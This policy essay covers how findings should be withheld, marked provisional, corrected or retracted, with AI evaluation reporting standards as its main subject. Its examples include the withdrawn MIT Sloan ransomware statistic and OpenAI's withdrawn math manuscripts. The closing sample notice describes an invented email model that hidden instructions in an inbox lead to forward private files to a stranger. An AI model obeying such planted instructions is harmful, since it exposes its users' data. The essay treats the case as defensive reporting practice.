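In July 2026 Anthropic published details of the HAWK attack and of an attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) noted that neither affected any system in use. Anthropic also published the lattice research of 30 November, which had no practical consequences for current systems, but withheld the findings that did affect cryptography in use. This policy is sensible, but anyone who notices the pattern can conclude that a finding is serious the next time Anthropic withholds details.

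Suppose an evaluator runs 400 tests, of which 20 produce dangerous results. It withholds those 20, and another 19 harmless results are unpublished because of ordinary delays. The chance that an unpublished result is dangerous is then 20/39, or about 51%, compared with 5% across all the tests. If the evaluator also withheld 171 other harmless results, the chance would fall to 20/210, or about 10%, but the public would lose 171 reassuring results that were safe to publish.

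A better approach is for evaluators to decide before testing what they will publish about every model. If an evaluator always releases the test date and the name of the body that checked the test, and never releases scores for the most sensitive tasks, a missing score reveals nothing about the model. The evaluator still needs to be able to issue a warning, so people will take the absence of one as mild reassurance. The evaluator should say how long a warning could take, so that people don't rely on that reassurance too soon.

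Denials can also reveal secrets. The companies ruled out the post-quantum standards, and the Financial Times's sources ruled out RSA-2048, which left elliptic curves as the obvious candidate. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them. This would give defenders valuable evidence, but a company that tests ten algorithms and lists nine as resistant has effectively identified the weak one. It would have to withhold the full list until it was ready to disclose the weakness, or publish a list that also omitted some resistant algorithms.

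## A withdrawn claim about AI and ransomware

In April 2025, researchers linked to MIT published a paper claiming that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The paper included tables that showed why the claim was wrong, whereas few people could check the December cryptography warning, because its evidence was secret. The paper stayed online for almost seven months, and the notice that replaced it didn't mention an error.

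### How eight groups became 80% of attacks

The claim comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre at MIT's business school. Working papers are drafts that researchers share before peer review. According to the executive summary, "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" in 2023 and 2024. The body of the paper makes a narrower claim about 2024 alone, that 80.83% of recorded attacks "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI".

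Siegel and colleagues had therefore counted attacks by criminal groups they believed used AI, whether or not those attacks involved AI. If a group had once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all its attacks could count. If AI played a part in one in every hundred of these groups' attacks, the true share would be under 1%, but this method would still give 80.83%.

They gave no rule for deciding which groups used AI, and their footnotes offer little support. For LockBit, the group with the most attacks, the footnote cites a general US government advisory about the group. For Akira, it cites a web page warning of AI-driven attacks in 2025, which isn't evidence of what Akira did in 2024. The evidence is strongest for FunkSec, because the security firm Check Point had found signs that its members used AI to help write their tools. But FunkSec carried out only 74 attacks, less than 3%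 of the total.

The total was wrong too. The calculation was

2,272 / 2,811 = 80.83%,

where 2,272 is the number of attacks by eight groups and 2,811 is supposedly the number of all recorded attacks. But a later table in the paper lists ten groups, whose attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The total left out everyone else. The table's title also calls all ten groups "AI associated", so by that label the answer should have been 100%. Security firms that monitor ransomware groups' websites counted more than 5,000 victims worldwide in 2024, which suggests that the eight groups were responsible for less than half.

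The paper gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks, as examples of "AI-powered" attacks. Both used a hacking tool stolen from the NSA to spread, and neither used AI. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. Criminals could have used AI in other ways in 2024, such as writing deceptive emails, but the paper didn't measure how often they did.

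### Who wrote it and who repeated it

Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk. Vidit Baxi was its co-founder and head of information security, and Sharavanan Raajah was a threat researcher there. The title page listed both affiliations. The paper's recommendations included using AI to measure cyber risk automatically, and it cited a Safe Security blog post about the company's approach.

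Safe Security used the result to promote its software in a post, *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity*, which described AI as "responsible for automating over 80% of ransomware operations". Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on the news site SecureWorld, that 80.83% of the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Both articles presented a count of groups as a count of attacks that AI carried out.

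The arithmetic is enough to reject the number, whoever produced it. But the company's interest gave MIT Sloan good reason to have an independent ransomware specialist check the paper before publishing it under the school's name.

### A removal without an explanation

By early November 2025, two well-known security researchers had publicly attacked the paper. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and wrote that it claimed "without any evidence" that almost every major group was using AI. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the spread of WannaCry in 2017, wrote that he burst out laughing at the title and laughed even harder at the methods.

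MIT Sloan then removed the paper and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* called this a retraction, but the note didn't use that word. Siegel told reporters the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. The second point is hard to reconcile with the paper, which had already reported a measurement to two decimal places.

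Someone who followed the old link would have learned that the paper was changing, but not that its main number had no basis. MIT Sloan's own article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, now has an editor's note saying that it no longer refers to "a working paper that is being updated following recent reviews". The note, which was still there in May 2026, doesn't identify the paper, the number or the fault. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the quarter of the withdrawal, lists the centre's prizes, talks and press interviews but doesn't mention the paper.

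The figure stayed online elsewhere. Sivesind's article still included it in July 2026. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* still included it in March 2026, although TechRadar had reported the withdrawal. These are old articles rather than new citations, but people who find them through a search engine may not know that the paper was withdrawn.

In October 2026, CBS News reported a similar number in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The number comes from a different report, so it doesn't validate the old figure, though some readers will take it as confirmation. "Linked to" could mean that AI helped with 84% of attacks or that groups that use AI carried out 84% of them. The true share may well have risen substantially since 2024, given the increase in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC observed. Even if a sound study found 80% today, the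 2025 paper would still have been wrong about 2024.

### Five kinds of change

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises academic journal editors, publishes guidelines on when to correct or retract a paper. In 2024 NISO, the American standards body for publishers and libraries, added recommendations on how to display retractions and pass them on to databases. Neither body controls what a university puts on its website, but MIT Sloan could have followed their advice.

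| Change | When it fits | What happens to the original | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | New data or better methods change the result | It remains as an earlier version | IARC's reclassification of coffee |
| Correction | A small part is wrong and the rest is reliable | It stays, with the error repaired and the change marked | METR's repair of its curve-fitting program |
| Expression of concern | There are serious doubts, but nobody has settled them yet | It stays, with a warning | *Science*'s 2026 notice on a chatbot study |
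| Retraction | The findings are unreliable, whether through error or misconduct | It stays, marked as retracted | The IPCC's 2035 date for Himalayan glaciers |
| Replacement | An honest error runs through the whole paper, but the authors can repair it | The authors retract it and publish a new version that links to it | A Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, in 2018 |

COPE's guidelines cover every row except revision, which involves no error. The diet trial researchers retracted their paper after discovering that some participants had not been properly randomised. They published a new analysis the same day, with a similar result but more cautious wording about cause and effect.

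An expression of concern is useful when an editor has to warn readers before knowing how serious a problem is. The *Science* study found that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20%. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the researchers later found inconsistencies in their data, but they say a new analysis supports the result. MIT Sloan could have used a similar notice for a week or two while it examined the criticism, then retracted the paper.

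COPE advises that a retraction notice should give the paper's title and authors, be labelled a retraction, and state who is retracting the paper and why. Publishers should issue the notice promptly, make it free to read, and link it to the paper wherever possible. They should normally leave the paper online, clearly marked, so people can see what was wrong with it. NISO recommends adding "RETRACTED:" to the front of the title so the warning also appears in search results and reference lists.

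MIT Sloan did almost the opposite when it deleted the paper and described the problem as an update. An adequate notice would have needed only a few sentences:

*Retracted, November 2025. We no longer stand by the claim that 80% of ransomware attacks are AI-driven. We counted every attack by eight groups, without evidence that AI played a part in each one, and our total covered only ten groups. We have no estimate of the share of attacks that involve AI.*

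The last sentence of this example matters because readers who lose a number will want to know whether a better one exists.

### What notices achieve

Retraction reduces a paper's influence. *Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) found that yearly citations of biomedical papers fell by 65% after retraction, adjusting for the papers' age. But most of the remaining citations treat the paper as sound. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages citing biomedical papers that had already been retracted, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Some of those writers had probably finished their papers before the notice appeared, but that can't explain citations made many years later.

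Notices also tend to arrive late. *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (Peng, Romero and Horvát, 2022) examined online attention to 3,851 retracted papers. By the time of the retraction, people were mainly discussing the retraction itself, and interest in the findings had already faded. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a recent example, in which a journal published a study in May 2025 and retracted it in 2026, after other researchers had cited it hundreds of times.

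AI systems can also repeat retracted claims. In a test described in the AI Incident Database, Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The test was small and used GPT-4o, now an old model, but it shows why NISO wants retractions recorded in a form that software can read.

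Even people who see a correction don't always stop relying on the original claim. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message attributed the fire to paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire, such as thick smoke. They did this less often when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

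Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrected claims still had a small influence (a correlation of 0.05). Chan and colleagues (2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found a much larger influence (0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations). The two teams selected different experiments, many of them about invented events, so neither figure can predict how many people still believe the ransomware claim.

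Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well if the false claim came from a credible source, if people had heard it repeatedly, or if time had passed before the correction. All three were true of the ransomware paper. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, so a plain statement from MIT Sloan would probably have persuaded more people than criticism from Beaumont and Hutchins.

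### OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts

OpenAI handled an error much better in October 2026. On 6 October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. It warned that results without a computer-checkable proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse).

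OpenAI announced the withdrawal in a public changelog, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI added a notice to each of the three explaining the gap. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and replacing an obsolete citation.

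A mathematician who had downloaded one of the three could therefore find out within a day that it was wrong, and why. OpenAI had also identified the manuscripts that depended on the error. MIT Sloan did part of this when it removed references to the working paper from its own article, but it gave no reason, so other publications had little to act on.

Withdrawing work was easier for OpenAI than it would have been for Siegel and colleagues, who would have had to give up the number in their title. Mathematicians can agree on whether a sign is wrong, and OpenAI still had 719 manuscripts after the withdrawals. The three withdrawals don't show that the remaining manuscripts are correct. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors, and a single day was not enough to check hundreds of proofs.

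### When a revision looks like a confession

MIT Sloan's word "updated" would have suited a scheduled revision. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, publishes an estimate of each month's job growth before many employers have answered its survey. It revises the estimate in each of the next two months as late answers arrive, and once a year it adjusts its figures to match tax records. It announces the revision dates in advance and revises every month's figure, whether up or down. A large revision can occur even if no one at the bureau has made a mistake.

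The flaws in the ransomware figure were there when the paper was published, and no later data could have fixed them. Adding up a column in the paper's own table could have revealed them. An institution that calls such an error an update avoids some embarrassment, but it also leads people to suspect that genuine updates hide mistakes.

An official can lose her job over even a routine revision. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its figures for May and June.

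| Month in 2025 | Earlier estimate of jobs added | Revised estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 144,000 | 19,000 | −125,000 |
| June | 147,000 | 14,000 | −133,000 |

President Trump claimed, without offering evidence, that the numbers were rigged, and he dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the post in his first term, called the dismissal "totally groundless". The commissioner has a four-year term, but Trump was still able to dismiss McEntarfer after about a year and a half.

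The revisions were unusually large, and it was reasonable to ask why. But the combined change of 258,000 jobs was less than 0.2% of the approximately 160 million jobs in the United States. It looked enormous because the headline number is the difference between two months' totals, so a small change in a total can erase most of it. The revision for June cut that month's reported job growth by 90%. Each revision was about the size of the bureau's published margin of error for monthly job growth, which was then roughly 130,000 either way at the 90% confidence level.

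In its release, the bureau described the revisions as "larger than normal" and gave its standard explanation, that it had received more replies and recalculated its seasonal adjustments. A sentence on which employers had changed the June figure, and by how much, would have helped people who wanted to understand it. It probably wouldn't have saved McEntarfer's job, because the bureau had explained its revisions publicly for decades and the president still called them manipulation.

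The argument continued after her dismissal. In September 2025 the bureau's preliminary annual revision cut another 911,000 jobs from the estimate for the year to March, and the White House presented this as proof that the bureau was "broken". The leaders of the UK AI Security Institute and the US centre could face similar pressure when a revised test result embarrasses a minister. A published schedule would help them show that a change was routine, but only to people willing to look at it.

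## What current AI reporting standards require and omit

Three of the main standards for reporting AI tests call for details of how a test worked and how precise its score is, but have no rule for labelling a finding as provisional, updating it or retracting it. None requires a calendar of revisions like the Bureau of Labor Statistics'.

### The main documents

The broadest reporting guidance, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wrote for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, applies to every kind of evaluator and test. The network's *Best Practice*, dated July 2026, is a more technical guide for outside evaluators who run tests scored by a program or another AI model.

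NIST AI 800-2, from the US centre, gives voluntary guidance on the same kind of test. NIST announced the first draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and the network's July document still cited that draft.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that companies publish about their models. It has 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological abilities, each scored by a reviewer as one point, half a point or nothing. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel et al., 2026) presents software that collects published results from many sources and shows readers what each one leaves out.

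Some of these documents don't cover the tests that have caused the most alarm. The network's *Best Practice* excludes tests of AI agents, safeguards and how likely a model is to misbehave, although it notes many of its practices also suit tests of agents. It doesn't cover the UK institute's Zero Energy test or the US centre's hijacking test of DeepSeek.

### Eight items compared

| Item | Canadian guidance | Network's *Best Practice* | STREAM |
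|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | For almost all tests | Yes, or another measure of uncertainty | A measure of uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Test conditions | Model version, settings and prompts | The same, plus safeguards, provider and full logs | Model version, safeguards and the methods used to draw out the ability |
| Limits of inference | Yes | Limits of the test, but not how to interpret results | Which scores would rule an ability in or out |
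| Conflicts of interest | Yes | No rule | No rule |
| Withheld material | What to withhold, and from whom | Only a suggestion to keep test questions private | An independent body confirms the details |
| Provisional label | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Duty to update | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Correction or retraction | No rule | No rule for published results | No rule |

The NIST draft also covers the first few items. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalizing a result beyond what the test measured. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes further practices for sharing test details and transcripts.

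The Box Commons, a little-known standards group, objects in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that NIST's draft treats an evaluation as a one-time event. The comment says the draft doesn't discuss how often to repeat a test, what should trigger a new one or how results change over time.

### Which interval, and of what?

Telling evaluators to report an interval doesn't tell them what it should cover. Suppose a model always answers the same 80 questions in a 100-question test correctly and always fails the other 20. It will score 80% every time, so an interval for its score on those 100 questions has no width. For its score on similar questions, the 95% interval is 71% to 87%. CAISI's statistical guidance, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes these two quantities. The Canadian guidance calls for the interval on similar questions, which is usually what readers need, while the network's *Best Practice*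 doesn't specify which interval to report.

The *Best Practice* also advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another. Otherwise they may find prompts that suit those questions and overestimate the model. It suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score. This is good advice for a large test, but with 100 questions it might leave only 25. A model that answered 21 of them correctly would have an interval of 65% to 94%, about twice as wide as the interval from all 100. An evaluator with a small test may do better to write more questions.

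Even a narrow interval can hide a large uncertainty about what counts as harm. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test in which an AI model ranked the CVs of equally qualified Black and white men. They divided the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher, and tried two common thresholds for calling the result discriminatory.

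| Selection counts as discriminatory if the ratio is below | Share of cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 55% | 54% to 57% |
| 0.67 | 21% | 20% to 22% |

Each interval is less than three points wide, but the two results are more than 30 points apart. An evaluator who published only the first row would report the sampling error precisely without disclosing the choice that most affected the result.

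STREAM deals with uncertainty better than the other standards because it asks evaluators to explain what a score would mean and whether they decided that before the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. The test is probably easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert ability, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it has that ability. STREAM also asks evaluators to report what evidence would disprove their conclusion, whether experts disagreed about the results and how long they had to interpret them before the model's release. The time they had helps readers judge how settled a finding is.

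### Who paid, and what is missing?

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. STREAM, which is mainly for companies reporting on their own models, has no such criterion. A company's interest in its own results is obvious, but these reports often include work by outside evaluators. Readers would want to know whether the company paid those evaluators and whether it could stop them from publishing.

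Evaluation Cards records whether a result came from the developer, an outsider or both together. This helps, but the evaluators supply the information, and the label is too broad to show whether an outsider depends on the developer. A government institute and a contractor who hopes for more work from the developer could both count as outsiders.

STREAM has the most useful rule for withheld material. A company can leave out a dangerous detail without losing points if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. It can also black out most of a sample question while stating how hard the question was relative to the rest of the test. The December 2026 cryptography warning named no independent party of this kind.

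### After publication

The network's *Best Practice* comes close to a system for revisions, but it covers only the tests themselves. It recommends version numbers such as 2.1.3, in which the first number changes when evaluators redesign a test, the second when they adjust it and the third when they fix a bug. METR's new set of tasks in January 2026 would have changed the first or second number, and its repaired curve-fitting program would have changed the third. Readers could then have distinguished the two kinds of change, but they could not have told how much either mattered.

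*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, questions whether a published result for GPT-3.5 shows what AI can do now, and proposes a standard for reporting model versions and the methods testers used. An expert can tell from a version number that a result may be old, but a hospital manager who doesn't know which models are current needs a plainer warning.

Standards writers recognise that documents go out of date. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and warn that it may contain errors they will later disown, but they don't require the same warning in the reports that STREAM covers. NIST's announcement of its draft has an "updated" date of 10 February 2026, with no explanation of what changed.

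STREAM has one rule that would help with corrections. Reviewers give credit only for information in the report itself, not for information the company has published elsewhere. If evaluators applied this rule to corrections, they would have to add each one to the original report, even if they had already published it on a blog or in a changelog.

### Do evaluators follow the standards?

Ghosh and colleagues ran their software on about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They checked whether each result came with a few basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, test and score. None of the results for tests of agents included the evaluation plan or limits that the software looked for.

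For 180 pairs of models and tests that both companies and outsiders had reported on, the companies' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' included 17% on average. Much of the data comes from public leaderboards, so the software may have missed settings that appear only in a long report. The figures describe the field as a whole, and government institutes may do much better.

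Independent checks were also rare. For 98% of the pairs of models and tests, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where at least two organisations had published the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. Ghosh and colleagues didn't adjust that threshold for sampling error, so some of the gaps may be noise. The lack of a second score for most AI results is a good reason to treat many of them as provisional.

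Evaluation Cards has a field for whether a model or test is still in use, out of date or replaced, and another for a link to a plan registered before the test. Both fields depend on volunteers to fill them in, and both were empty throughout the collection.

Intervals are often missing too. Wilson and colleagues examined 28 sets of fairness results for AI hiring tools, and 21 gave only single figures with no measure of how much they might vary. Four of the other seven gave such a measure for every result. Researchers can therefore study a serious harm for years without agreeing to report basic uncertainty. The studies came from an earlier survey of algorithmic hiring, so they don't show how often the UK institute or METR reports an interval.

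There is less evidence on STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues tried their scoring system on several company reports and had five people score two of them to check whether the criteria were clear. They tested the standard's wording but did not survey how well companies comply.

### The European Union's qualified alert

Article 90 of the EU's AI Act sets out a formal procedure for reporting a suspicion about an AI model. A panel of independent scientists can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, which mainly concern how capable the model is.

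The alert must state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and include a contact at the company that provides the model. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant. The Commission must inform a board of member-state representatives before it acts on the alert. The Commission can then demand documents, run its own tests on the model and, if necessary, restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the market. The Act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026.

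The alert suits provisional findings because "reason to suspect" is a low threshold, so scientists don't have to wait for proof, and because the alert goes to an office with the power to investigate. But Article 90 doesn't require the panel to state a likelihood, its confidence or a date for an update. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the alert, so the lack of public alerts up to December 2026 doesn't show whether the panel had issued any. Confidentiality is reasonable while the AI Office checks a suspicion, particularly if the details could help an attacker. Once the office has finished, a hospital that uses the model would want to know the result.

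### Gaming, delay and buried warnings

The Canadian guidance warns that overly rigid forms could encourage gaming. A company might learn to fill in every box without telling readers much. The AI Security Institute reports that the network's members and the companies they consulted supported report templates but disagreed on how flexible they should be.

In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone had independently checked the answer key. But an honest report of a bad test can still get full marks, because STREAM grades only the reporting. A company could advertise its score of 28 out of 28, and many people would take it as a safety rating. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by showing what is missing without giving a grade. That is better for public evaluators, who need readers to notice particular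 gaps more than they need a score. Some fields are also hard to game. If an evaluator promises an update by 26 January and doesn't publish one, anyone can see that it missed the date.

Reporting forms also take time to complete. Some of STREAM's criteria apply only to human scoring and others only to automatic scoring, so an evaluator would typically answer about 23 of the 28 for one test, which would take nearly four hours at ten minutes each. A report on ten tests would take about 31 hours, even if the evaluator wrote the overall conclusions only once. That is too long if attackers may already be using the weakness.

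Evaluators can do most of that work before they have results, though. The *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators draft and approve their report before they start testing the model. They can describe the test, its known limits and their relationship with the developer at that stage. If they find something urgent, they can add the result and the advice to a short notice, then publish the full report later.

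All the policy specialists whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. Evaluation Cards therefore opens with a plain summary of what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The specialists liked the summary, but Ghosh and colleagues interviewed only 12 people in all and have not yet tested whether it helps readers understand results.

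Both forms and ordinary prose can bury a warning under routine details. The UK institute wrote its Zero Energy post without a fixed form and described the setup error well below the claim it affected. A short form with a fixed place for the main caveat would have made that harder.

### A model notice

The notice below reports an invented finding about an invented model, Harrow 2.1, which reads and answers email for its users.

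| Provisional finding 2027-03 | In a simulated inbox, hidden instructions made Harrow 2.1 forward private files |
|---|---|
| Status | Provisional. First published 12 January 2027. We will publish an update by 26 January, even if nothing has changed. |
| What we found | The model sent private files to a stranger in 14 of 60 runs (23%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 35%). |
| Test conditions | We used one simulated inbox and left the maker's safeguards on. The model could send email without a person's approval. |
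| Our judgement | There is a 55% to 75% chance that an attacker could do this to a real user. The evidence is limited to one simulated inbox. |
| What we don't know | We don't know how often attackers try this, so we can't estimate how many people it will harm. |
| What to do now | Have a person approve every outgoing attachment. You don't need to stop using the model. |
| What would change this | We will retract the finding if a fault in our inbox caused the failures. We will revise it if further tests change the rate. |
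| What we are withholding | We are withholding the wording of the instructions. The national cybersecurity agency has read them and repeated the attack in our inbox in 5 of 20 runs. We will publish them when the maker repairs the model, or on 12 April 2027 if that comes first. |
| Our interests | The maker gave us free access and saw this notice two days early, but could not change it. It does not pay us. |
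| Use this notice until | 12 April 2027, and only for version 2.1. |
| Changes | None so far. We will list every revision, correction or retraction here and email everyone who received this notice. |

The title includes "provisional" and "simulated" because many people will read only the title. The notice gives the advice before the details about withheld material and interests, so that a busy office manager can act on it without reading the rest. The agency's runs confirm that the evaluator reported its test accurately, but they used the same inbox, so they add little evidence about real inboxes.

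Without the promise of an update "even if nothing has changed", a reader in March couldn't tell whether the evaluator was still investigating, had found nothing new or had moved on to another model. An evaluator with too few staff to meet a two-week deadline easily could choose a later one. If it misses the deadline, it should say so in the notice and set a new one.
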